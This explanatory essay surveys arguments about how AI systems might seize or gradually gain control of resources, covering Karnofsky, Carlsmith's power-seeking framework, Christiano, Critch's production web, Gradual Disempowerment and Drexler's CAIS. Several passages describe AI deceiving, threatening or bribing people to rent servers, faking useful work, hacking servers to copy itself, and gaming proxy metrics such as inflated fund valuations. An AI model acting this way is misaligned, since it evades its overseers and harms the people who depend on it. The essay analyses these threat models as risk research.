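The fourth assumption comes from estimates about brains, but it can also be estimated from language models. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it performs roughly two operations per active parameter, which is an adjustable number the model uses for that token. If a model has 200 billion active parameters and produces 50 tokens per second, one copy needs 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 50 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Producing text usually wastes more of a chip's capacity than training does,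 so suppose it uses only 10 percent of the hardware's speed, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in total. The hardware could then run 5 million copies, leaving out the extra computation needed to handle long documents.

The two methods agree partly by luck, as changing one assumption at a time shows.

| Assumptions | Copies at once |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's running cost | 4 million |
| Cotra's central running cost, ten times higher | 400,000 |
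| Language model, 200 billion active parameters, 50 tokens per second | 5 million |
| The same, with a model ten times larger | 500,000 |
| The same, with the original model at 5 tokens per second | 50 million |

The last row shows a problem with counting copies at all, because the same hardware can run a few fast copies or many slow ones. Fifty tokens per second is more than ten times as fast as people speak, but nobody knows how many tokens equal an hour of a skilled person's work, and the number surely varies by task. The sixth assumption is also doubtful for 2026. Current agents match skilled people on many software tasks, which doesn't show that they can do everything a remote worker does.

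### What the headcount does not settle

Karnofsky takes seriously the objection that people could unplug the servers. An open revolt would fail while most copies of the AI systems sit in a few large data centres, so he expects the systems to behave well and wait as businesses install more of them. The systems would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property and servers that people could not easily shut down.

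He suggests several ways AI systems could get a secure base. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them, so that on paper everything belonged to a human. They might fake the signs of useful work while using a company's own servers for something else. Or they might already operate enough military equipment to defend a site. From a secure base, they could earn money, develop weapons and break into other computers.

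*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* accepts that such a takeover is plausible but does not treat the hundreds of millions of copies as critical to the conclusion. Karnofsky's own appendix supports this criticism. He imagines a case where people cautiously run very few AI systems, and one of them hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some human allies and earns money to rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like people running a trading business. The AI reaches a large population only at the end of this story, so the argument cannot depend on starting with one.

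Having many copies would not be enough by itself either. According to the critique, the manager of a trading firm would struggle to use a million new employees, who would all need job descriptions, supervisors and useful work. New products need physical prototypes, trials and regulatory approval, which extra thinking only partly speeds up. The developer might have only six months to two years before rivals had similar systems. The critique also mentions ways around the management problem. For example, more capable copies could supervise the rest, and scientific research may divide easily into separate tasks.

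How well AI systems coordinate seems to matter more than how many there are. Karnofsky argues that AI systems owned by different companies and governments would not keep each other in check if they sided with each other against people. That is true, but he starts by assuming that they would side with each other. Copies of one model probably have similar goals, and Carlsmith agrees that this makes cooperation more likely. He adds that each copy might want power only for itself, as clones of a selfish person would, and that people could monitor the messages between copies. If four million copies didn't cooperate, the others would mostly be obstacles to any one that tried to take over.

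Karnofsky's argument lowers the level of skill AI systems would need to seize resources, but not the range of skills. In his scenario, they recruit allies, trade, run laboratories and design weapons, and no copy has to do any of this better than a good human professional. A population of systems that can only trade, however large, could not carry out this scenario.

### Prepotent AI and the virus

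Critch and Krueger call an AI "prepotent" if it transforms the Earth and nobody can stop it. Steering the change in a different direction would not count as stopping it. They avoid starting from superintelligence because its definition includes abilities that a dangerous system might not need, and because Bostrom's arguments seem to assume something close to a rational agent. They propose looking for smaller sets of capabilities that would be enough to make an AI prepotent, and suggest technological autonomy, replication speed and social acumen.

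Technological autonomy means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. A system with this ability could build other prepotent systems, or expand its own industry until people had no more say over it than animals have over ours. No narrow system could meet this definition. A program that predicts protein shapes better than every biologist can't design a factory, find the materials or work out why a production run failed.

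In Critch and Krueger's analogy, a virus uses its host's cells as material for copies of itself. To do this, it only has to get past the immune system, which they call "a domain-specific problem". The corresponding danger from AI would be systems that copy themselves and use up physical resources faster than people can intervene.

A narrow system could have part of this capability. Computer worms already spread through software flaws without any model of the people who own the machines. An ordinary worm stops spreading once engineers fix the flaw it uses, but a program with superhuman skill at finding new flaws, and no other skill, might keep ahead of the repairs and occupy a large share of the world's computers.

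Keeping the infected machines would be harder for a worm, because people supply the electricity and spare parts. They could shut the machines down and start again with clean ones, but this would be enormously expensive. If they judged it too expensive, the worm would have taken computing power irrevocably without general intelligence or even a plan.

A narrow system is much less likely to be able to do the same with land, metals or factories. A virus finds everything it needs inside the cell, but a machine that copied itself physically would need mines, chip plants and power stations, and would have to adapt when people bombed or blockaded them. This would again require something close to technological autonomy, unless people had already built automated factories and connected them to the network.

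The third capability Critch and Krueger list is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources. To show that this is possible in principle, they point out that the "natural language outputs" of one person did much to bring about the Holocaust. The example shows that words can mobilise a state, but it is weaker evidence about narrow systems, because that person also built a party, chose allies and saw which institutions to capture. A system that only predicted which messages people would find persuasive might win votes for whoever used it. To gain resources for itself, it would also have to choose what to ask for and how to respond to refusals.

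Replication speed is thus the only one of the three capabilities that a truly narrow system could plausibly have, and it would mainly help the system seize computing power. The virus also shows how limited this kind of seizure can be, since it directs each cell's machinery only until the host dies.

### Many skills at once

Outside this special case, a takeover seems to need strategy, hacking, persuasion, research, engineering and the management of large organisations. One objection is that, to win, an AI would have to be close to the best in the world at all of these, because it would face specialists in each. No person comes near this, and sceptics expect AI to specialise too.

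The strength of the objection depends on how closely the skills are correlated. Suppose being "close to the best" means being in the top 0.1 percent of people. If six skills were unrelated, the share of people in the top group for all six would be 0.001⁶, or one in 10¹⁸, so there would almost certainly be no such person among 8 billion. If the skills were perfectly correlated, the same 0.1 percent, or 8 million people, would be in the top group for all six. The actual number of such people lies somewhere in between, but the lack of obvious examples suggests it is far below 8 million.

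A larger general-purpose AI model with more training usually improves at nearly everything, whereas a person who spends ten years on law can't spend them on chemistry. GPT-4, for example, was better than GPT-3 at almost every kind of task. Developers also have commercial reasons to train models in most of the skills needed to seize resources, because a system that could run a multinational company would need nearly all of them.

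A general model whose skills rise together might surpass every human at all six and still lose to specialised AI systems at each one, if those systems existed and were on the human side. Such competition makes a takeover by a single system harder in a world with many strong AI systems, much as Carlsmith suggests. It is less of an obstacle in Karnofsky's scenario, where specialists cooperate and no individual system has to be good at everything. It hardly matters for small seizures, because the strategic agent running the pension fund would need to outwit only some trustees, an auditor and a bank's fraud department, who are unlikely to be the best in the world at these skills.

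### Whether an attempt would be worth it

A system that could perhaps take over might still have good reasons not to try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes the conditions on planning and goals that a system must meet before it faces this decision. It also lists five factors in the decision: how satisfied the system is with its best alternative, how much it values the world after a successful takeover (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (inhibition), how likely it is to succeed, and how bad a failed attempt would be.

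Carlsmith gives no formula, and he doubts that ambition and inhibition combine in a simple way. A rough version still shows how the factors interact. Let *p* be the chance of success, *A* the value of success, *I* the cost of the inhibitions, *F* the value of failure and *S* the value of the best alternative. An attempt is worth making if

*p*(*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

or, when *A* − *I* is greater than *F*, if

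*p* > (*S* − *F*) ÷ (*A* − *I* − *F*)

In the February 2025 version of his framework, Carlsmith applies the factors to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. If she succeeds, she will have to leave the country and live under another name, and she also dislikes lying and stealing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her present life is worth 50 to her, getting caught is worth 0, and life on the run with the money is worth 70, minus 10 for her moral objections. She should steal only if her chance of success is above 50 ÷ 60, or 83 percent, so she doesn't. If she hated her job and valued her present life at 20, the threshold would be 33 percent and she would steal the money.

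The classic argument about superintelligence avoids this calculation by assuming that takeover is easy and can be done in many ways. When *p* is close to 1, the risk of failure hardly matters. With many routes available, the system can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. A system forbidden to lie, for instance, might find a plan that doesn't meet its own definition of lying. A slight preference for the world after takeover is then enough for the system to choose takeover.

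A slightly weaker assumption can reverse the conclusion. Bostrom's imagined system takes over the world to make sure its one paperclip exists. Suppose it is already 99.9 percent sure, and a successful takeover would make it completely sure, but there is a 1 percent chance that the attempt fails and somebody destroys the paperclip. Trying would lower the chance that the paperclip exists from 99.9 to 99 percent. If the system can take over only by certain means, such as lying to people or hacking data centres, even fairly crude training against lying and hacking might deter it.

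A cautious system with a good alternative would therefore need to be much more capable before it tried to seize resources than it would need to be to have some chance of succeeding. But the threshold can be much lower for small seizures, because the system may lose almost nothing if it fails. Suppose we replace the employee with an AI agent whose supervisors respond to a blocked attempt by restarting the task. If failure is worth 49 instead of 0, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls from 83 percent to 9 percent. An agent of modest ability could then have reason to try often, and could occasionally succeed.

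Waiting is also risky, because a developer may replace the system, or a more capable rival may arrive, before the system is nearly certain to win. This gives some reason to expect clumsy attempts before successful ones. Karnofsky agrees that there would probably be warning signs but doubts that people could rely on them, since people in civil wars and revolutions quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together.

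Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, argues that takeover could be a poor choice even for an AI system likely to succeed. A system that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and legally buy a gigantic number of them. War is wasteful, other AI systems would have reasons to resist, and the loser might be shut down. Carlsmith's framework can accommodate this argument, since letting AI systems earn money and own things makes the best alternative to takeover more valuable.

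Another commenter replied that a takeover need not be violent or illegal. AI systems might persuade people of an ideology that served the systems' interests, or lobby for laws that let them expand at people's expense. Barnett doubted that anyone could reliably tell such propaganda from honest persuasion in advance, and said his argument concerned violent and unlawful takeover. He conceded that it did not address peaceful takeover, in which people voluntarily hand control to AI systems over time.

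## How control could pass to systems that do not seek it

AI systems could gain control by the peaceful route that Barnett set aside without seeking power. People choose a number to stand in for what they want, and a system learns to raise it better than they can. Organisations that let the system decide then grow faster than those that check each decision. After some years, everyone else relies on the results, and taking the decisions back would require greater sacrifices than anyone is willing to make.

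The general assistant that ran the pension fund for ten years followed roughly this path without ever disobeying. The claim that the same thing could happen to whole economies and governments is much harder to establish, because many more people would have to go along with it.

### Goals that are easy to measure

The failure described in Part I of *What failure looks like* doesn't require the influence-seeking policies that Christiano worries about in Part II. In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts his behaviour and search for actions that lead to the vote. These methods suit any goal that people can measure easily and quickly, but they don't help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because he can't soon measure whether she would help create the kind of society he wants.

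Christiano gives five pairs of goals:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing what they know |
| Raising the life satisfaction people report | Helping them live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

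The goals on the left are already easier to pursue. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can search through a huge number of strategies, and institutions already favour what they can measure. The goals on the right need not become any harder to pursue, but people who reason about what they want would have less and less influence compared with systems that improve by trial and error.

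The last pair matters most for control of resources. Suppose the trustees judge their investment program by the fund's reported value at the end of each year. A human manager might think of a few dozen ways to raise that value, most of which involve making good investments. A program that searches through millions of options might find private loans, which rarely trade and so have no market price. The fund has to estimate what they are worth, and some accepted methods give higher estimates than others. The program could raise the reported value every year by buying such loans and using the most generous method. The trustees would not find out that the loans were worth less than reported until they tried to sell them.

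Christiano expects people to respond to problems like this by improving their proxies and banning particular abuses, which he thinks will work for a while. As the systems become more complex, designing the fixes becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people leave that job to trial and error as well, with another easily measured target. He imagines police forces that reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. Some states might hold back, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

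*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes a historical counterexample to this. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving many optimisation problems. He used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer chose. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

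Dantzig could see at once that the plan to drink vinegar was absurd, and no rival was gaining an advantage by following it. People in Christiano's cases tend to have neither safeguard, because a false sense of security feels much like a justified one, and a company that gives up a profitable proxy may lose business to companies that keep it. Bad proxies therefore don't seem enough to cause a handover unless something also stops people from abandoning them.

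### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story in which competition passes control to AI systems. It begins with "management assistant" software that studies a company's cash flows, working methods and internal messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them and even settle disputes. Companies that automate less fall behind.

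Over time, mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from anyone outside it. Most of the human workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

Oversight weakens for fairly mundane reasons. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Their goods are so cheap that it is hard to show in court that the companies harm consumers, which is the test antitrust law uses. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure which it is, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer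 need to appease anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one variation, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

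He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Talking the whole group out of going can even be easier than talking one person out of it. Similarly, shutting down one AI company might achieve little if a competitor would take its place.

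Three versions of a story with the same ending illustrate this idea, but they are not evidence that real economies behave this way. The ending depends on misalignment as well as competition. The companies' actual objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that early training happened to produce, so the software is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the people it serves want. If it did what shareholders wanted, it would presumably not keep building factories while the shareholders ran out of water.

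A version of this could also happen with more obedient software. Suppose monthly board meetings slow a company's deals. If the board fears its rivals, it may tell the software to stop asking for approval, even if it would prefer that every company keep holding meetings. The software obeys, and the company makes more and more choices that its directors would have rejected if they had seen them.

Control could start to pass to AI systems while people are still doing much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people are still named as responsible for it.

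### Why economies and states serve people

Institutions could come to serve people less even if nobody intended it, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument has six claims, which use "alignment" for how well any system, human or artificial, gives people what they want:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
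2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems influence each other, so misalignment can spread. A company can use its wealth to shape regulation, for example, and then use the regulation to become wealthier.
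6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might even struggle to survive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, and the customer usually has the money because he or she also does work that somebody values. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. This does not settle how much human work AI would have to replace before that happened.

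States have also depended on their people for labour, taxes and soldiers. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated armies had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. They also needed officials and police officers, who could refuse an order. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a future AI-funded state to today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Such states depend less on taxpayers, so they can more easily ignore them.

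David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks people without jobs would have little leverage except political activism, and that a government facing millions of full-time activists might restrict civil liberties to survive.

The oil comparison gives the argument some support, but the pattern has exceptions. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy with generous public services, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, few of whom do paid work. This doesn't refute the claim, since pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners, but it suggests that institutions can keep serving people for a long time without needing their labour.

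Dependence on AI could grow before AI is better than people at the work. If students and employers expect software to take over a profession, they have less reason to invest in training for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to use the software. Employing people also involves taxes, safety rules and minimum-wage rules, few of which apply to AI.

A government could respond by taxing AI profits and giving everyone an income. This would help people as consumers, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

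*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar cycle inside government. Officials treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more decisions. People lose the skills they no longer practise, and eventually they can't challenge the decisions at all, even though they keep their votes and formal authority. This may overstate the loss, since people can relearn skills with effort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence on AI is not enough.

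*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this drift can happen even if every AI system follows its local instructions. For instance, a program that schedules a retailer's deliveries can work perfectly in an economy that produces less and less for human customers.

### Damage that accumulates

Social systems can also fail without handing control to anything. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and usually involves a superintelligence. An accumulative one builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until another shock causes a permanent collapse.

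Her thought experiment is set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers can get in through household devices, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

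In this scenario, people lose control of the world's resources but no AI system gains it, as when a program ruins a pension fund. The scenario is still relevant to handovers of control because a weakened society might delegate more to AI systems in an emergency, just as the fund's trustees might sign over full authority during a market crash.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out organised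 opposition that could slow it down.

### How much a growth advantage matters

Both the production web and *Gradual Disempowerment* assume that companies which delegate to AI will outcompete those that don't. A simple model shows how quickly this could change an economy. Suppose that delegating firms start with 1 percent of all capital, and that the other 99 percent grows at 5 percent a year. If delegating firms grow at a rate *g*, the ratio of their capital to everyone else's after *t* years is

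(0.01 ÷ 0.99) × ((1 + *g*) ÷ 1.05)^*t*

They hold half of all capital when this ratio equals 1, which gives

*t* = ln 99 ÷ ln((1 + *g*) ÷ 1.05)

This takes about 163 years if they grow at 8 percent and about 21.5 years if they grow at 30 percent. The starting share matters much less than the growth rate. Firms growing at 30 percent would need only about 11 more years if they started with a tenth as much capital.

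The slower firms don't have to shrink for this to happen. In the 30 percent case, their capital has nearly tripled by the time their share of the total falls to half. After 43 years, they have about eight times their starting capital but only 1 percent of the total. Their owners are richer than before but have almost no say in what the economy produces. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

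The model leaves out a lot. Slower firms would probably copy the faster ones, which would speed up the change. Governments might intervene. The faster firms also could not keep growing at 30 percent once they made up most of the economy, unless the whole economy grew that fast.

More importantly, the whole difference in growth in the model comes from delegation. But a firm might use the same AI and keep a human board that can overrule it. If keeping the board reduced annual growth only from 30 to 29 percent, firms without such boards would take about 595 years to increase their share of capital from 1 to 50 percent. Keeping people involved would surely slow growth more at a high-speed trading firm than at a hospital.

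The model tracks only which firms have the capital, and people may still own all of those firms. If the shareholders can collect the profits and replace the software when they dislike its decisions, rapid growth makes them rich without giving AI control.

### Davidson's objection

The researcher Tom Davidson develops this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. If AI does all the work, people will stop earning wages, but some of them will still own capital. If the AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to those owners. If the systems earn wages, developers can keep copying them until wages fall to roughly what it costs to run one, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax any earnings above that cost.

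Davidson thinks competition doesn't change this. An owner who wants to keep up with rivals can let AI make as much money as possible with no supervision and still own the proceeds. He agrees that most people could lose their economic influence this way, but thinks it would pass to a small number of other people.

Davidson makes a similar argument about government. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If developers have solved the alignment problem, these people will have truthful AI advisers, who will warn them that they are about to lose power. They are also few enough to reach an agreement that prevents it. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either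 of these.

Davidson then tries to build the best case for the other side. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and gradually come to accept that it pursues its own preferences some of the time. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99 percent of the value they produce to their own ends. He finds this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

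These systems are misaligned but don't seek power, so even his sceptical account allows for a handover. A handover would require AI that serves people badly but is still worth using because those who don't use it would fall behind.

If power merely became concentrated among a few people, AI would not control resources in the sense used here. A few hundred shareholders who could redirect the world's factories would still control them, however little say anyone else had.

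### What happened to the kings

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's notes that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, Kulveit thinks people could still lose power without a small group gaining it, because formal ownership and office don't always bring real power. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors date from about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. The present king can't, although the government still does many things in his name.

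Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, not the people running it. Those people would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. The alternative, AI personally loyal to a president, would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight it.

Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's reply gives no mechanism that would stop the officials from changing the goals, which seems to be the main gap in his argument.

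Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about property. Kulveit points out that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and Davidson answers that they already do. Another commenter says this dependence might matter more in future, because if everyone lived on investments, one failure to enforce property rights could do much more harm than it would today. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

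Another commenter objected to the example of the crown, arguing that British kings peacefully gave up their remaining power only after kings had lost power by force. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, the American colonies broke away in a war, and the French executed Louis XVI. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems taking over some countries by force, and other countries then surrendering to their own AI systems under threat.

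The rejoinder seems right about the history. The crown shows that a legal title can long outlast the power it once carried. But that power went to Parliament and later to voters, who had fought for it, so the crown is not an example of power passing to something that never sought it.

Duvenaud gave a less violent example in his interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and often knew the new entrepreneurs personally. Yet most of the new wealth went to others, and as far as he knows the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer. They resemble the slower firms in the growth model, whose capital was invested in the wrong place. But the people in Davidson's argument would own the fast-growing firms, as if the aristocrats had owned the factories. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't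 go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

The pension fund with the general assistant comes closer to supporting Kulveit's argument than either of these cases, because its trustees lose control of most decisions but keep their title and office. This seems less likely to happen to the heads of the largest states and companies, who could afford to keep a human team in reserve.

One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly hand over control. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for giving an AI full control of everything afterwards. If enough leaders accepted, the rest might have to follow or lose their positions much sooner.

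## Whether the handover needs general intelligence

None of these accounts of handover requires AI that wants power, but most require AI that can do nearly everything people do. In the summary of *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose influence because machines become more competitive than humans "in almost all societal functions", including paid work, decision-making, art and companionship. This requirement is easy to miss because the paper stresses that AI could improve in small steps, without any single breakthrough.

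The argument for a handover would fail if AI lacked general intelligence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. If AI took over only a few more tasks, people would presumably move again, and economies and governments would still need them.

That sounds a lot like requiring general intelligence. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow AI could help someone build a bioweapon or carry out large cyberattacks, but that loss of control does depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It doesn't explain why, and the answer depends on whether one system must have all the abilities or they could be divided among many systems.

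The premise also requires less skill than it might seem to, because a machine that does worse work than a person can still be more competitive if it is cheap enough. A company that pays $2,000 to have a manual translated may accept a clumsier translation for $5.

### One broad system or many narrow ones

Breadth is a property of a single system. The coverage of a collection of systems is the range of tasks that at least one of them can do. A thousand narrow systems could in principle cover most of an economy, even if each could do only a small part of the work.

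Suppose the pension fund's trustees replace their general assistant with forty narrow programs, each doing one job, such as valuing private loans, forecasting pension payments or filling in the regulator's forms. On an ordinary day, the programs do everything the assistant did. Then the government introduces a kind of pension that nobody has offered before. The assistant could read the new law and work out what to change, but none of the forty programs can, so somebody has to build another one.

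Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built an account of advanced AI around this situation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pointed out that companies mostly deploy AI as services, such as translation or image recognition, and can combine specialised services to provide complex ones. He expected the range of services to grow until it covered almost any task, and called the result "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS).

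He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. When a new task falls in a gap between tiles, the system passes it to a service that develops new services. This takes more time and resources the first time, but the new service then fills the gap. If the development service fails, the task goes to broader systems that do AI research and use even more resources.

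Drexler concludes that such a collection, once integrated and able to extend itself, is general artificial intelligence. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides, says that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI. Drexler rejects the assumption that general intelligence has to belong to a single agent with its own goals.

This seems right, and it mostly answers the question about the premise. General intelligence includes competence at unfamiliar tasks, which a fixed set of services lacks. Societies constantly face unfamiliar tasks, such as responding to a new disease or a new kind of fraud, so machines that performed almost all of society's functions for more than a few years would have to handle them. Together, the machines would be generally intelligent, even if none of them was individually. If people built each new service instead, they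 would still be doing one of the most important jobs.

Whether an AI counts as one system or many also depends partly on how it is described. Drexler describes a translation model in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from thousands. The networks specialised during training, without anyone assigning them roles. Users see one translator, but an engineer could reasonably call it a large collection of specialised networks.

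### Who does the coordinating

A team of specialists achieves little unless something divides up the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "patchwork AGI" for general ability that arises from many agents, none of which is general. In its example of producing a financial report, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third analyses trends. An orchestrator assigns these jobs and writes the summary.

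In that arrangement, much of the generality is in the orchestrator, which has to work out what a good report contains, assign each part to a suitable agent, and handle conflicting figures. An orchestrator that could do this for most kinds of work would be close to generally intelligent.

A market could spread this knowledge out. Agents would buy skills from each other and learn from prices what was in demand, so no participant would need to understand the whole. Tomašev and colleagues also think agents might find and borrow each other's skills with no central coordinator. Either way, demand has to start with someone. If the final customers are people, they still steer the market through what they buy.

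People can also do the coordinating. If the trustees' staff decide when to use each of the forty programs and what counts as success, they control the fund while doing perhaps a hundredth of the work. Tomašev and colleagues describe the reverse, in which AI collectives set their own objectives and hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical errands or specialist advice. The share of tasks people do is therefore a poor measure of how much they control.

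Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep authority over strategy, because quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. This is plausible for a decision such as whether to build a factory. It is less reassuring if a company's directors approve every suggestion because they can no longer judge the alternatives.

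*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a team of specialised language models can outperform a single generalist on complex tasks. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025) lists problems that arise when agents work together, including delays, deadlocks and planning that never ends. However, these specialists are often general language models with narrow instructions. If forty such models could run a company together, that would not show that forty narrow programs like AlphaZero could do the same.

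Better coordination could make a collection of AI agents much more capable without any change to the agents themselves. In the theoretical model of *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), an operator can tip a population of agents into system-wide coordination just by improving how they route tasks and communicate. Tests of individual agents would not detect the change. But the agents' own ability also matters, since crude agents can sustain "a coder and a reviewer, not an organization".

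### If people keep 5 percent of the tasks

Suppose machines do almost all the tasks in an economy, say 95 percent, and only people can do the rest. Whether people keep any leverage then depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The model that Korinek and Suh (2024) set out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* combines tasks in a standard way. If machines keep working as normal and people supply a fraction *x* of their usual work, output as a share of its normal level is

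Y = (0.95 + 0.05 × *x*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

If tasks are perfect substitutes, this becomes 0.95 + 0.05*x*, so withdrawing all human labour reduces output by 5 percent. If σ is 0.5, the value Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, it becomes 1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05/*x*), which falls to zero as *x* does. If production needs every task in fixed proportions, output equals *x*.

| Human work still supplied | Output if tasks are perfect substitutes | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if proportions are fixed |
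|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 95.2% | 50% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 69.0% | 10% |
| 1% | 95.05% | 16.8% | 1% |
| None | 95% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle case, people could stop production completely, but only if nearly all of them took part. If half the work continued, output would fall by less than 5 percent. A government or company that persuaded a tenth of the workers to stay would keep more than two-thirds of its output.

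Real economies contain both bottleneck and supplementary work, a distinction Restrepo (2025) draws in *We Won't be Missed*. Bottleneck work has to expand or become ever more valuable if output is to keep growing, while supplementary work doesn't. His examples of possible bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, decision-making and policing. Hospitality, crafts and the work of judges may be supplementary.

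Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work and that computing power keeps growing without limit. From these assumptions he proves that machines take over all the bottlenecks, though people may keep some supplementary work. Output becomes roughly the sum of what computers and people each contribute, instead of depending on both together. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed."

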